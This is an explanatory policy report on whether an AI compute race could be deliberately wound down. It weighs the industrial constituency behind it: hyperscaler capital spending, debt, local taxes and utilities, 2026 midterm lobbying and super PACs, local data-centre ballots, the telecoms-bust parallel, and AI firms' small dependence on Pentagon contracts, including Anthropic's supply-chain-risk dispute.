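# Can an AI race be wound down once industries depend on it?

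## What an industrial constituency is and how it could outlast a threat

In the AI race, a handful of American companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The race already supports a large industry. People who earn their living from that industry would have reason to defend the race even if the case for it weakened, for instance if China slowed down or the technology turned out to be too dangerous to hurry.

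A programme's industrial constituency is the firms, workers, investors, officials and districts whose income depends on it continuing. A wind-down is a deliberate, lasting reduction in the activity that makes up a race. It differs from a pause, which leaves everything in place for a restart, and from a market crash, which nobody decides on. The fullest record of governments attempting a wind-down comes from the end of the Cold War. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union had each built a large arms industry against the other.

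### The race and who runs it

Many of the American developers hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, might follow soon after, and some writers think the country that gets there first could dominate the world. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House released an AI Action Plan that opens by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in Asia Times.

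China is probably not running the same race. Rendall and colleagues think it is not yet determined to reach superintelligence first. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan described a Chinese policy of putting AI into factories, health care and government services, while American developers race each other to AGI. David Edelman said on the same podcast that on the American side the race looked to him more like "a rationalization of policy" after the fact. If Edelman is right, news that China had stopped would remove only part of the support for the spending, because much of that support rests on commercial motives.

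Both contests run on compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. The research group Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, with wide margins of error for most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI calculated that the five largest "hyperscalers", Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) puts American compute at roughly seven times China's and the American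 laboratories' lead at six to nine months. Chan cited estimates of a trillion dollars or more in spending on American data centres and computing infrastructure in 2027.

### Eisenhower's warning

Dwight Eisenhower gave the best-known warning about an industry of this kind in his farewell address as president on 17 January 1961. He said the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, because civilian manufacturers could switch to making weapons when the country needed them. The Cold War had since forced it to create a permanent one. Three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and the country spent more on its military each year than the net income of all American corporations.

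Eisenhower thought the arms industry necessary, but he worried about "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex" (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*). "Unsought" includes influence that nobody plotted to gain. A legislator whose district has one dominant employer will think about that employer before voting, even if nobody from the company calls. Eisenhower also gave a less famous warning that public policy "could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Research had grown costly, the federal government paid for a rising share of it, and the people who understood the new weapons increasingly depended on government contracts.

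In 2025 Joe Biden adapted Eisenhower's phrase "military-industrial complex" to "tech-industrial complex", a term that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies to the alliance of business and government behind American AI. Eisenhower's arms makers sold mainly to the government, which could in principle stop buying, but private investment pays for most of the American AI effort, so Congress has no single budget line to cut. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) argues that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies, and notes that by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that a Stanford index tracked.

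### Olson's logic of collective action

Eisenhower did not explain why one industry should outweigh the whole electorate that pays for it. Four years later, the economist Mancur Olson gave an explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He showed that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and would all gain. Most social scientists had assumed that they would. Each member of the group receives the benefit whether or not he helped to win it, and in a large group his own effort makes no visible difference, so everyone leaves the work to others.

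A programme's spending can be concentrated on a few jobs while its cost is spread across every household. Suppose a programme costs $2 billion a year and supports 10,000 jobs in one district. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Households (TTLHH)* (2025) lists 134.8 million American households, so the programme costs each of them about $15 a year on average. It spends $200,000 a year per job, more than 13,000 times the cost per household.

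A person has a financial reason to act when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the amount by which his action raises the chance of success, *b* is what he stands to gain, and *c* is what the action costs him. For a household that wants the programme cancelled, *b* is $15. If a letter to Congress raises the chance of cancellation by one in a million, which is a generous estimate, the letter is worth about a thousandth of a cent to the household. If the main contractor earns a 10% profit, or $200 million a year, a lobbying campaign that raises the programme's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth $2 million a year to the firm.

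Each worker has a great deal to lose, but 10,000 people are a large group in Olson's sense, and one more letter from the plant changes little. Olson argues that large groups organise only with the help of selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual has contributed. A union has one if it can make membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association offered journals and help against malpractice suits. Doctors joined for these benefits, and their membership funded the lobbying as a by-product. Taxpayers and consumers have no comparable incentives.

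Small groups can often do without such devices. In a later summary, *collective action*, Olson (2008) considers an industry of two equal firms. Each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does for the industry, which may be reason enough to start alone, and each has reason to bargain with the other about sharing the cost. With ten firms, each gets a tenth of the benefit, and with a million, a millionth. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, which is well within the range where Olson expects cooperation. As evidence, he noted that 825 of the 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of the late 1940s represented business, and that 153 of 421 trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. These counts show which groups organise, but they are weaker evidence of which groups get what they lobby for.

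Olson also set a limit to his argument, which people who cite him tend to leave out. An industry is powerful on questions that mainly concern itself, because it is often the only organised party, but business as a whole is a large group and has the usual trouble organising. The National Association of Manufacturers got about half its money from about 5% of its members, and it could not stop measures it opposed from passing. Particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes in those years, while business in general failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare.

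The $15 sum ignores the programme's benefits, and taxpayers do not get the $15 back from a cancelled programme if the government spends the money elsewhere. Olson thought his theory was of little use for religious and philanthropic groups, whose members act from other motives, and people who oppose AI on moral or safety grounds may resemble those groups more than they resemble taxpayers. Some of AI's burdens also fall on a few people, such as the neighbours of a new data centre, who have as much reason to organise as a contractor does.

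### Four channels of influence

Legislators defend the employers in their districts because the workers vote there. Layoffs also quieten people who would otherwise favour cuts. A mid-1990s article in The American Prospect described leaders of the car workers' and machinists' unions who had tried for years to trim defence spending but could not continue while layoffs overwhelmed them. Connecticut politicians openly admitted that they had to support the Seawolf, a submarine designed to fight the Soviet navy, if they wanted to be re-elected. A contractor can widen the effect through political engineering, spreading a programme's contracts over many districts so that cancelling it would hurt many legislators.

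Firms use campaign money and lobbying to reach legislators who have no plant at home to protect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from AI. In its submission to the government on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a global competition. Abiri argues that the belief in winning by deregulation persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The examples show that the companies made an argument that suited them, but it is harder to show that the argument changed any official's mind, since many officials already agreed.

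**People moving between industry and government.** Olson noted in the 1960s that lawyers, former officials and retired congressmen in Washington sold individual firms help in getting what they wanted. An official who hopes for a job in an industry also has a reason not to offend it while still in government. In AI, the supply of experts adds to the industry's influence. According to Chesterman, around 70% of new PhDs in the field go to industry, up from about 20% two decades ago, so a government that wants people who understand frontier models (the most capable at a given time) will find most of them at the companies that build them.

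Military budgets depend on the scenarios that experts write about the threat. In 1993 the Pentagon based its plans on fighting two regional wars at once, and The American Prospect reported estimates of as much as $90 billion a year for each war. Planning for one war would have produced a very different budget, yet Congress rarely debated the scenarios. AI companies now write about the threat too. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind, and it recommends tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' access to advanced compute. Anthropic competes with those laboratories. Its advice may still be right, but its interest in the outcome is a reason to get a second opinion and check for threat inflation, which means describing a rival as more dangerous than the evidence supports.

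Advice and spending can reinforce each other. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how officials and internet users in both countries discussed R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 nearly matched its American rivals with a small fraction of the compute people had assumed was necessary. American officials took this as a reason to build data centres faster, though it could also have weakened the case for building more. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and new institutions, and people then cite the results as proof of the race. Because they studied texts, their evidence concerns how people justify the spending and doesn't establish what caused it.

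A programme may also outlast the threat that first justified it if its constituency can find a new reason for it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how the debate over American controls on AI computing power moved from preventing dangerous uses to industrial competitiveness and deals. Large investments made this shift easy.

### Three predictions for a declining threat

Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year on fifty programmes of $2 billion each, and the threat that justifies them falls by half.

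One prediction is that spending falls as the threat does. The total would drop towards $50 billion, perhaps after a delay while existing contracts run out, and programmes meant to counter the part of the threat that has disappeared would be cut first. Defenders of military spending would have lost their best argument, and it would still have to compete with tax cuts, pensions and health care, which have constituencies of their own.

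A rival prediction is that the lobby keeps total spending near $100 billion and officials find new missions for the old programmes. Olson cites a similar observation by the sociologist Max Weber, that an organisation may continue after it has become meaningless because some official makes a living out of it.

Total spending could also fall while particular programmes and sites survive. It might drop to $60 billion, with thirty programmes remaining because of strong local backing, including several that no longer serve a purpose. This outcome fits Olson's limit best. In a national debate over the whole budget, an arms industry faces other large interests, but when the question is whether to keep one submarine or base, its supporters may be the only people who take part.

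Total spending alone cannot show which prediction is right. It could fall to $60 billion because spending tracks the threat, or it could fall that far and still include many programs that survived only because they were protected. The only way to tell is to compare the programs that survived with those that were still useful. A recession or a fight over the deficit could also reduce spending while the threat stayed the same. Every comparison also needs a measure of the threat from people whose income does not depend on the threat.

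### When a wind-down counts as done

Without a standard for what counts as a wind-down, any bad year for an industry could be mistaken for one. A workable standard has to cover how large the cut is, how long it lasts and how easily the industry could resume. The thresholds are partly a matter of convention, but a cut is clearly more than a pause if it is at least a quarter, lasts ten years and would then take years to reverse.

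A cut in spending looks larger when measured from a peak year than from a long-run average, and inflation can hide or exaggerate it. In the 1990s, published estimates of a single American defence cut differed by more than a factor of two for these reasons. The fair comparison is with the average of several years before the decline, adjusted for inflation. A cut in AI should be measured in computing capacity rather than money or electricity, because chips improve. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, roughly nine or ten times, while its computing capacity grew about 17 times. At that rate of improvement, a company could give up around two-fifths of its electricity over two years and still have as much computing capacity as before.

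Ten years includes at least two American presidential elections, each of which could bring in a government that reverses the policy. A cut that lasts only as long as the president who made it has not been tested in this way. Ten years also gives the constituency time to shrink, as workers retire or find other jobs and suppliers leave the business.

Capacity to resume is best measured by how many months or years it would take to get back to the former level. It never disappears entirely, since even Eisenhower's ploughshare makers, who had no arms industry, could eventually produce swords. Keeping some capacity may even make a cut acceptable, because a government that fears its rival will cheat wants a way back. But the plants and teams it keeps for that purpose need money every year, and the people who work in them remain a constituency for starting again. AI makes this harder to manage, because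 a data centre can switch to other work without losing its chips, and a trained model is a file that its owner can store at almost no cost.

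## How to measure the interests behind the AI compute buildout

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the compute buildout, meaning the construction of AI data centres and the chips, power supply and debt that go with it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies' capital spending, which covers buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January they planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for 2026, and by October they expected $720–740 billion.

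These totals overstate spending on AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, but only $51.1 billion of that went to its cloud business, and the rest includes warehouses. The totals also include construction abroad. They are still the best single measure of the constituency's size because the companies publish them every quarter and auditors check the annual accounts.

### Capital spending and economic growth

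Hyperscaler capital spending rose from 0.3% of American GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* by Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Forecasters expect it to be about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029, roughly the share that the United States spends on its military.

The effect on American growth is smaller than these shares suggest because GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, the project adds $40 million to American GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, economists at the Bank of Italy, made this correction for the first nine months of 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). They used the official category for computers, related equipment and software, which is wider than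 AI. This investment seemed to add more than one percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter, but the figure fell to about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. The corrected figures for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Over the three quarters, the investment accounted for about a fifth of all growth. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters.

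The contribution to growth is probably larger now, since the four companies have raised their spending sharply. But it depends on how fast spending rises, so even very high spending adds nothing to growth in a year when it stays flat. Slok warns that a boom which adds about 0.85% of GDP a year could shrink at a similar pace. If half of the lost spending would have gone on imports, the direct loss to American output would be a little over 0.4% of GDP a year. Falling share prices and lost construction wages would add to that loss. A president would notice a loss of that size, though it would be much smaller than the one in the housing bust, when housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP to 3.0% in under three years.

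Imports also reduce the number of US voters who depend on the buildout. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips, and many of the finished servers come from Mexico and Vietnam. Workers in those countries would lose out if the buildout stopped, but they have no representative in Congress.

### Jobs, taxes and power

Data centres employ many people during construction and few afterwards. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, studied the industry in the state with the world's largest cluster of them. A typical building of 250,000 square feet took 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once open, it employed about 50 people full-time, about half of them contractors. The biggest AI campuses contain many such buildings and employ more people, but even several hundred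 jobs are few in a House district of about 760,000 residents, whereas a shipyard can employ thousands of people in one town for decades.

Electricians, pipefitters and other building workers move from site to site, so they depend on the next project. They would lose work within months of a ban on new construction. A limit on how companies use the chips they already own would affect them much less, at least until it reduced orders for new buildings. A wind-down could therefore face different opponents depending on whether its rules restricted construction or chip use.

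Tax revenue can tie a place to data centres more firmly than jobs do. The Virginia study found that the industry supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five localities where it was well established. A county near the top of that range pays teachers and police officers with data-centre money, so its board has good reason to defend the industry even if few residents work in it. State governments often have less to gain, because many of them exempt the equipment from sales tax. In Texas the cost of this exemption is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites that figure from the campaign group Good Jobs First. Rural Texans who were losing schools resented the exemption.

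Electric utilities have a longer-lasting interest. American regulators generally let a utility earn a set return on what it builds. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion power station to serve a data centre, funds half of it with shareholders' money, and is allowed a 10% return on that half. The shareholders earn about $50 million a year at first. The power station may run for forty years, while Google expects its servers to last six. If the data centre closes early, the utility will want its other customers to cover the remaining cost, unless its contract makes the data centre pay. The utility and its household customers therefore both have an interest in keeping an existing data centre open, even if they disagreed about building it.

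### Debt and long commitments

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres easily out of their own profits. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025. By Fitzgerald's count it fell to $62 billion the following year, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, use its savings or bring in partners. Meta has agreed to fund only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion in total, and it will rent the buildings once they are ready.

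Pension funds and insurers buy much corporate and private debt, and pension savers also own the hyperscalers' shares through index funds. Many households with no other connection to AI would therefore lose money in a wind-down. By Olson's logic, these savers are unlikely to organise, but the fund managers and lenders might.

The companies have also committed to future spending. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on 2 November 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the commitments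 equal about thirteen years of revenue, so the company must either keep growing or renegotiate them.

Adding the Alphabet and Anthropic figures together would be a mistake, because the same data centre can appear as a commitment in both sets of accounts. Anthropic rents computing from cloud companies, including Google, and those companies order chips and power partly to serve Anthropic. These ties also mean that if Anthropic cut its spending, its suppliers would lose a customer, and Amazon and Google would also lose part of the value of their investments in Anthropic.

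Nearly all of this depends on private customers. Carpinelli and colleagues compared the costs and rental income of one high-density rack of Nvidia chips, which costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. Cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6–10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, and running it cost around $0.2 million. At those prices, a rack in constant use would pay for itself in about a year, but large customers negotiate discounts and an idle rack earns nothing. Customers also have to cover the rent. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

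### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The quarter's total was only about four cents for every $100 of Anthropic's revenue alone, so the three companies could spend many times more if a law threatened their income.

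Election spending was larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Undisclosed-donor groups are nonprofits that can campaign without naming their donors.

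Two networks of super PACs sought opposing AI policies. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a single federal AI law that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network.

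Olson expected a handful of firms to cooperate, but they did not cooperate on AI rules. According to Gage's figures, groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million on the midterms, and groups that opposed them spent $27.9 million. The groups that wanted stricter rules included Guardrails Alliance, which got some of its money from teachers' unions and some from employees of AI companies. Total "AI money in politics" is therefore a poor measure of how hard the industry would fight a limit.

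Supporting regulation is different from supporting a wind-down, however. Public First asked for safeguards on the most advanced AI, and a company can meet safety rules while buying more compute every year. Anthropic has to pay for the commitments described above. Its donations are good evidence that it would accept some rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose, but they are little help in predicting how it would react to a law that cut its revenue.

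The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written a New York law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate.

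After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it had spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, by different counts, supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost.

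These results are weak evidence about how much the money influenced the elections, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and Republicans lost with and without support from AI companies. The results of the groups that campaigned against the industry's allies are weak evidence for the same reason. All 11 of their targets lost, but most were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Most of the money spent in those losses came from cryptocurrency companies, though, which spent more than $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. The safest reading is that Leading the Future could not protect candidates from an unpopular cause. It still had more than $20 million in the bank and told reporters that it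 was preparing for 2028.

Build American AI, a group that does not disclose its donors and is allied with Leading the Future, launched a separate campaign in August to defend data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It said it had $50 million in the bank, and it had already paid more than half a million dollars for a list of followers, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). The industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition, has set up local-sounding groups such as Virginia Connects in eight states. With 50 permanent workers in a building, the industry has to look beyond its own employees for supporters, whereas a defence contractor can ask its employees to write to Congress.

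### The opposing constituency

Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. People often overstate the importance of an issue when a pollster names it, and Ruddock, who is sympathetic to the opposition, accepts that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

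The local ballots are better evidence, because voters were deciding only about data centres. Data centres lost 40 of 41 votes across ten states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). In Ohio, all ten cities and villages that voted on charter amendments supported by Conserve Ohio, a cross-party group, passed them, some with more than 70% of the vote. Opponents in these places had already organised well enough to get a measure on the ballot, so the average American town might be less hostile. But the industry lost almost everywhere despite having money to spend on persuasion.

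Opponents have also gained some control over state decisions. In Georgia, Democrats won their first majority since 1996 on the commission that regulates electricity prices. Data centres' effect on bills had become an issue in earlier elections to the commission. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a pause in data-centre construction, and so has Hannah Pingree in Maine. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa asked the governor for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, and was then elected to replace him.

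Local resistance was stopping projects well before the midterms. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed by local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025 (*$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed amid local opposition*, 2025). The two figures should be weighted differently, since a delayed project may still open a year late. A company that loses one site can also often build at another, so neither figure measures how much compute the country went without.

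People who live near data centres object mostly to electricity bills, water use, noise and tax breaks. Developers could meet some of these objections by paying for their own power stations or giving up tax breaks, and a coalition that wants less AI could then lose these residents as allies. Some moratoria last only until a legislature writes rules, and these pause construction but leave existing data centres running.

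### The telecoms bust

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Their investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, by Slok's figures, and then collapsed, which helped cause a mild recession. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. In 2025, AI capital spending passed the telecoms peak as a share of GDP.

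Telecoms companies had more of the usual sources of political strength than AI companies have now. Local telephone companies had workers and customers in every congressional district and long experience of lobbying regulators. Lobbying could win better rules, but it did not bring in enough paying customers to cover the industry's debts, and building stopped once lenders lost confidence. The industry's size did not protect it because it depended on money from customers and creditors who were free to leave.

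A collapse like the one in telecoms is less certain for AI. Much of the new fibre lay unused, while Carpinelli and colleagues found data centres running close to full capacity. The hyperscalers also have large profits from advertising, shopping and software, which most of the bankrupt telecoms builders lacked. And the buildout could become big enough for the government to rescue. The government let WorldCom fail, but in 2008 it bailed out banks after the housing bust because their losses threatened the whole financial system. AI spending at 3% of GDP would lie between these two cases, and the more of it that banks, insurers and pension funds finance, the more it would resemble the 2008 case.

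A bust would not count as a wind-down. The fibre-optic cables laid during the telecom boom stayed in the ground after 2002, and other companies bought them cheaply and used them. AI chips lose their value faster than cables do, but a new owner could buy a bankrupt company's data centres, models and chips and continue the race.

### How this constituency would respond to a wind-down

The AI industry has a great deal of capital and few permanent local jobs. It is therefore likely to fight hardest over national rules, where money and expertise matter most, and to do worse in local votes, where a contractor with thousands of employees would be strong. The midterms fit this pattern: Leading the Future asked for a federal law that would override the states, while towns rejected data centres by large margins. The likely exceptions are counties that rely on data-centre taxes and utilities that have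 built power stations to supply data centres. They have the most to lose from a closure, and compensating them would probably cost far less than compensating investors.

The industry's dependence on private revenue makes the constituency fragile, because a fall in sales or a loss of confidence among lenders could shrink it within a year or two, whatever Congress wanted. But it also lets the industry continue without new support from Congress. AI companies get some income from defence contracts, but most of their money would keep coming if Congress did nothing, so opponents would have to pass a law to limit the buildout, while the industry would only have to block it.

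## How far AI companies depend on defence contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The contracts let the military use the companies' models and agents for combat, intelligence and office work.

The $200 million is the most that the Pentagon can order under each contract. The four companies compete for task orders, which are separate jobs with their own prices, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. The government commits money only when it signs an order, and it pays as the company delivers. A company that won orders worth $30 million would earn only that amount. Actual spending could therefore be very small compared with the $800 million of AI contracts reported in headlines.

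The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, including about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, but Congress has to approve the money before it can be spent. Spread over two years, the four contract ceilings come to $400 million a year, or 3% of that request. Most of the money for military autonomy is meant for companies such as Anduril that build drones, boats and their control software, and much less is meant for developers of frontier models.

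### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was on it early, and by the end of August 2026 the platform also offered ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

The Pentagon reported that GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users in May 2026. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the Pentagon's count at the start of July as almost 1.7 million. James Mazol, a senior official, still gave the figure as 1.7 million in late September. That was probably out of date, because another official said in the same week that the platform had had more than two million users in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

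Mazol's figure includes everyone who has ever used the platform, out of a workforce of about 3 million. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes his estimate that around 500,000 people use it nearly every day. That number is the better guide to how much the military would miss these tools. At the start of 2025, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at all. OpenAI's February 2026 announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", but that is roughly the number of people who could have used it.

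In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Four of them are large cloud providers and Nvidia makes the chips those providers buy, so the companies building AI's computing capacity are now military suppliers too. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use" of their products. Anthropic, which had refused similar terms, was not on the list.

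### The dependence ratio

A company's dependence ratio is its yearly defence revenue divided by its total yearly revenue. AI developers do not publish what the Pentagon pays them, so this estimate uses the contract ceiling instead. Anthropic's ceiling was $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is an annual rate of $68 billion, so the ratio is about 0.15%.

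| Company | Defence or government revenue used | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Contract ceiling, against 2024 revenue | 0.03% |
| Anthropic | Contract ceiling, against revenue in late 2026 | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Contract ceiling, against revenue in mid-2025 | 1.8% |
| Palantir | Sales to the US government, 2024 | 42% |
| Lockheed Martin | Sales to the Pentagon, 2024 | 65% |
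| Anduril | No published accounts | Nearly all |

The shares for Palantir and Lockheed Martin come from their annual reports. Palantir sells data-analysis software, and its figure includes sales to civilian agencies, so the military share is lower. Anduril, a private company, makes drones and other autonomous weapons and has almost no customers outside defence and security.

Anthropic's ratio of defence contracts to sales fell from 1.8% to 0.15% in little more than a year because its other sales grew twelvefold. A prime contractor, one of the large firms that deal directly with the Pentagon, can rarely expand its other sales like this. If the Pentagon halved its purchases, Lockheed would lose about a third of its sales and would struggle to find another buyer for its fighter jets. This difficulty in finding other buyers is why so many arms makers merged in the 1990s.

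The ceiling overstates Anthropic's dependence if the Pentagon ordered less than the maximum, but it also leaves out sales through other companies. In March 2026, Anthropic's executives told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue depended on Pentagon work, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That would be between 1% and 5% of the company's revenue, which was then on track for almost $20 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. The executives had a reason to estimate high because they were trying to show serious harm, but their estimate covers more of the business than the ceiling does.

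Wider use of GenAI.mil would not make AI companies much more dependent on defence contracts. If the Pentagon paid $20 a month for each of its 3 million people, it would spend $720 million a year across all its suppliers. Even if Anthropic received all of that, it would add about 1% to the company's revenue at the late-2026 rate. Agents that work for hours at a time could cost far more than $20 a month, so heavy users might eventually raise the Pentagon's spending.

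### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic had worked on classified networks since June 2024, and its contracts banned using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

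Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

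On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The company's executives expected the label to cost it more than $150 million of recurring revenue immediately, as well as between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that rely on the Pentagon. The finance chief estimated the total loss for 2026 at between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars, according to S&P Global. By September the company said the label had already cost it billions.

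Anthropic lost its largest military customer but still grew faster than almost any large company ever has. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which began four weeks after the designation, and kept growing in the third. The dispute could still have cost it billions in sales, because nobody knows how much it would have sold otherwise. For most prime contractors, losing their largest military customer would be fatal.

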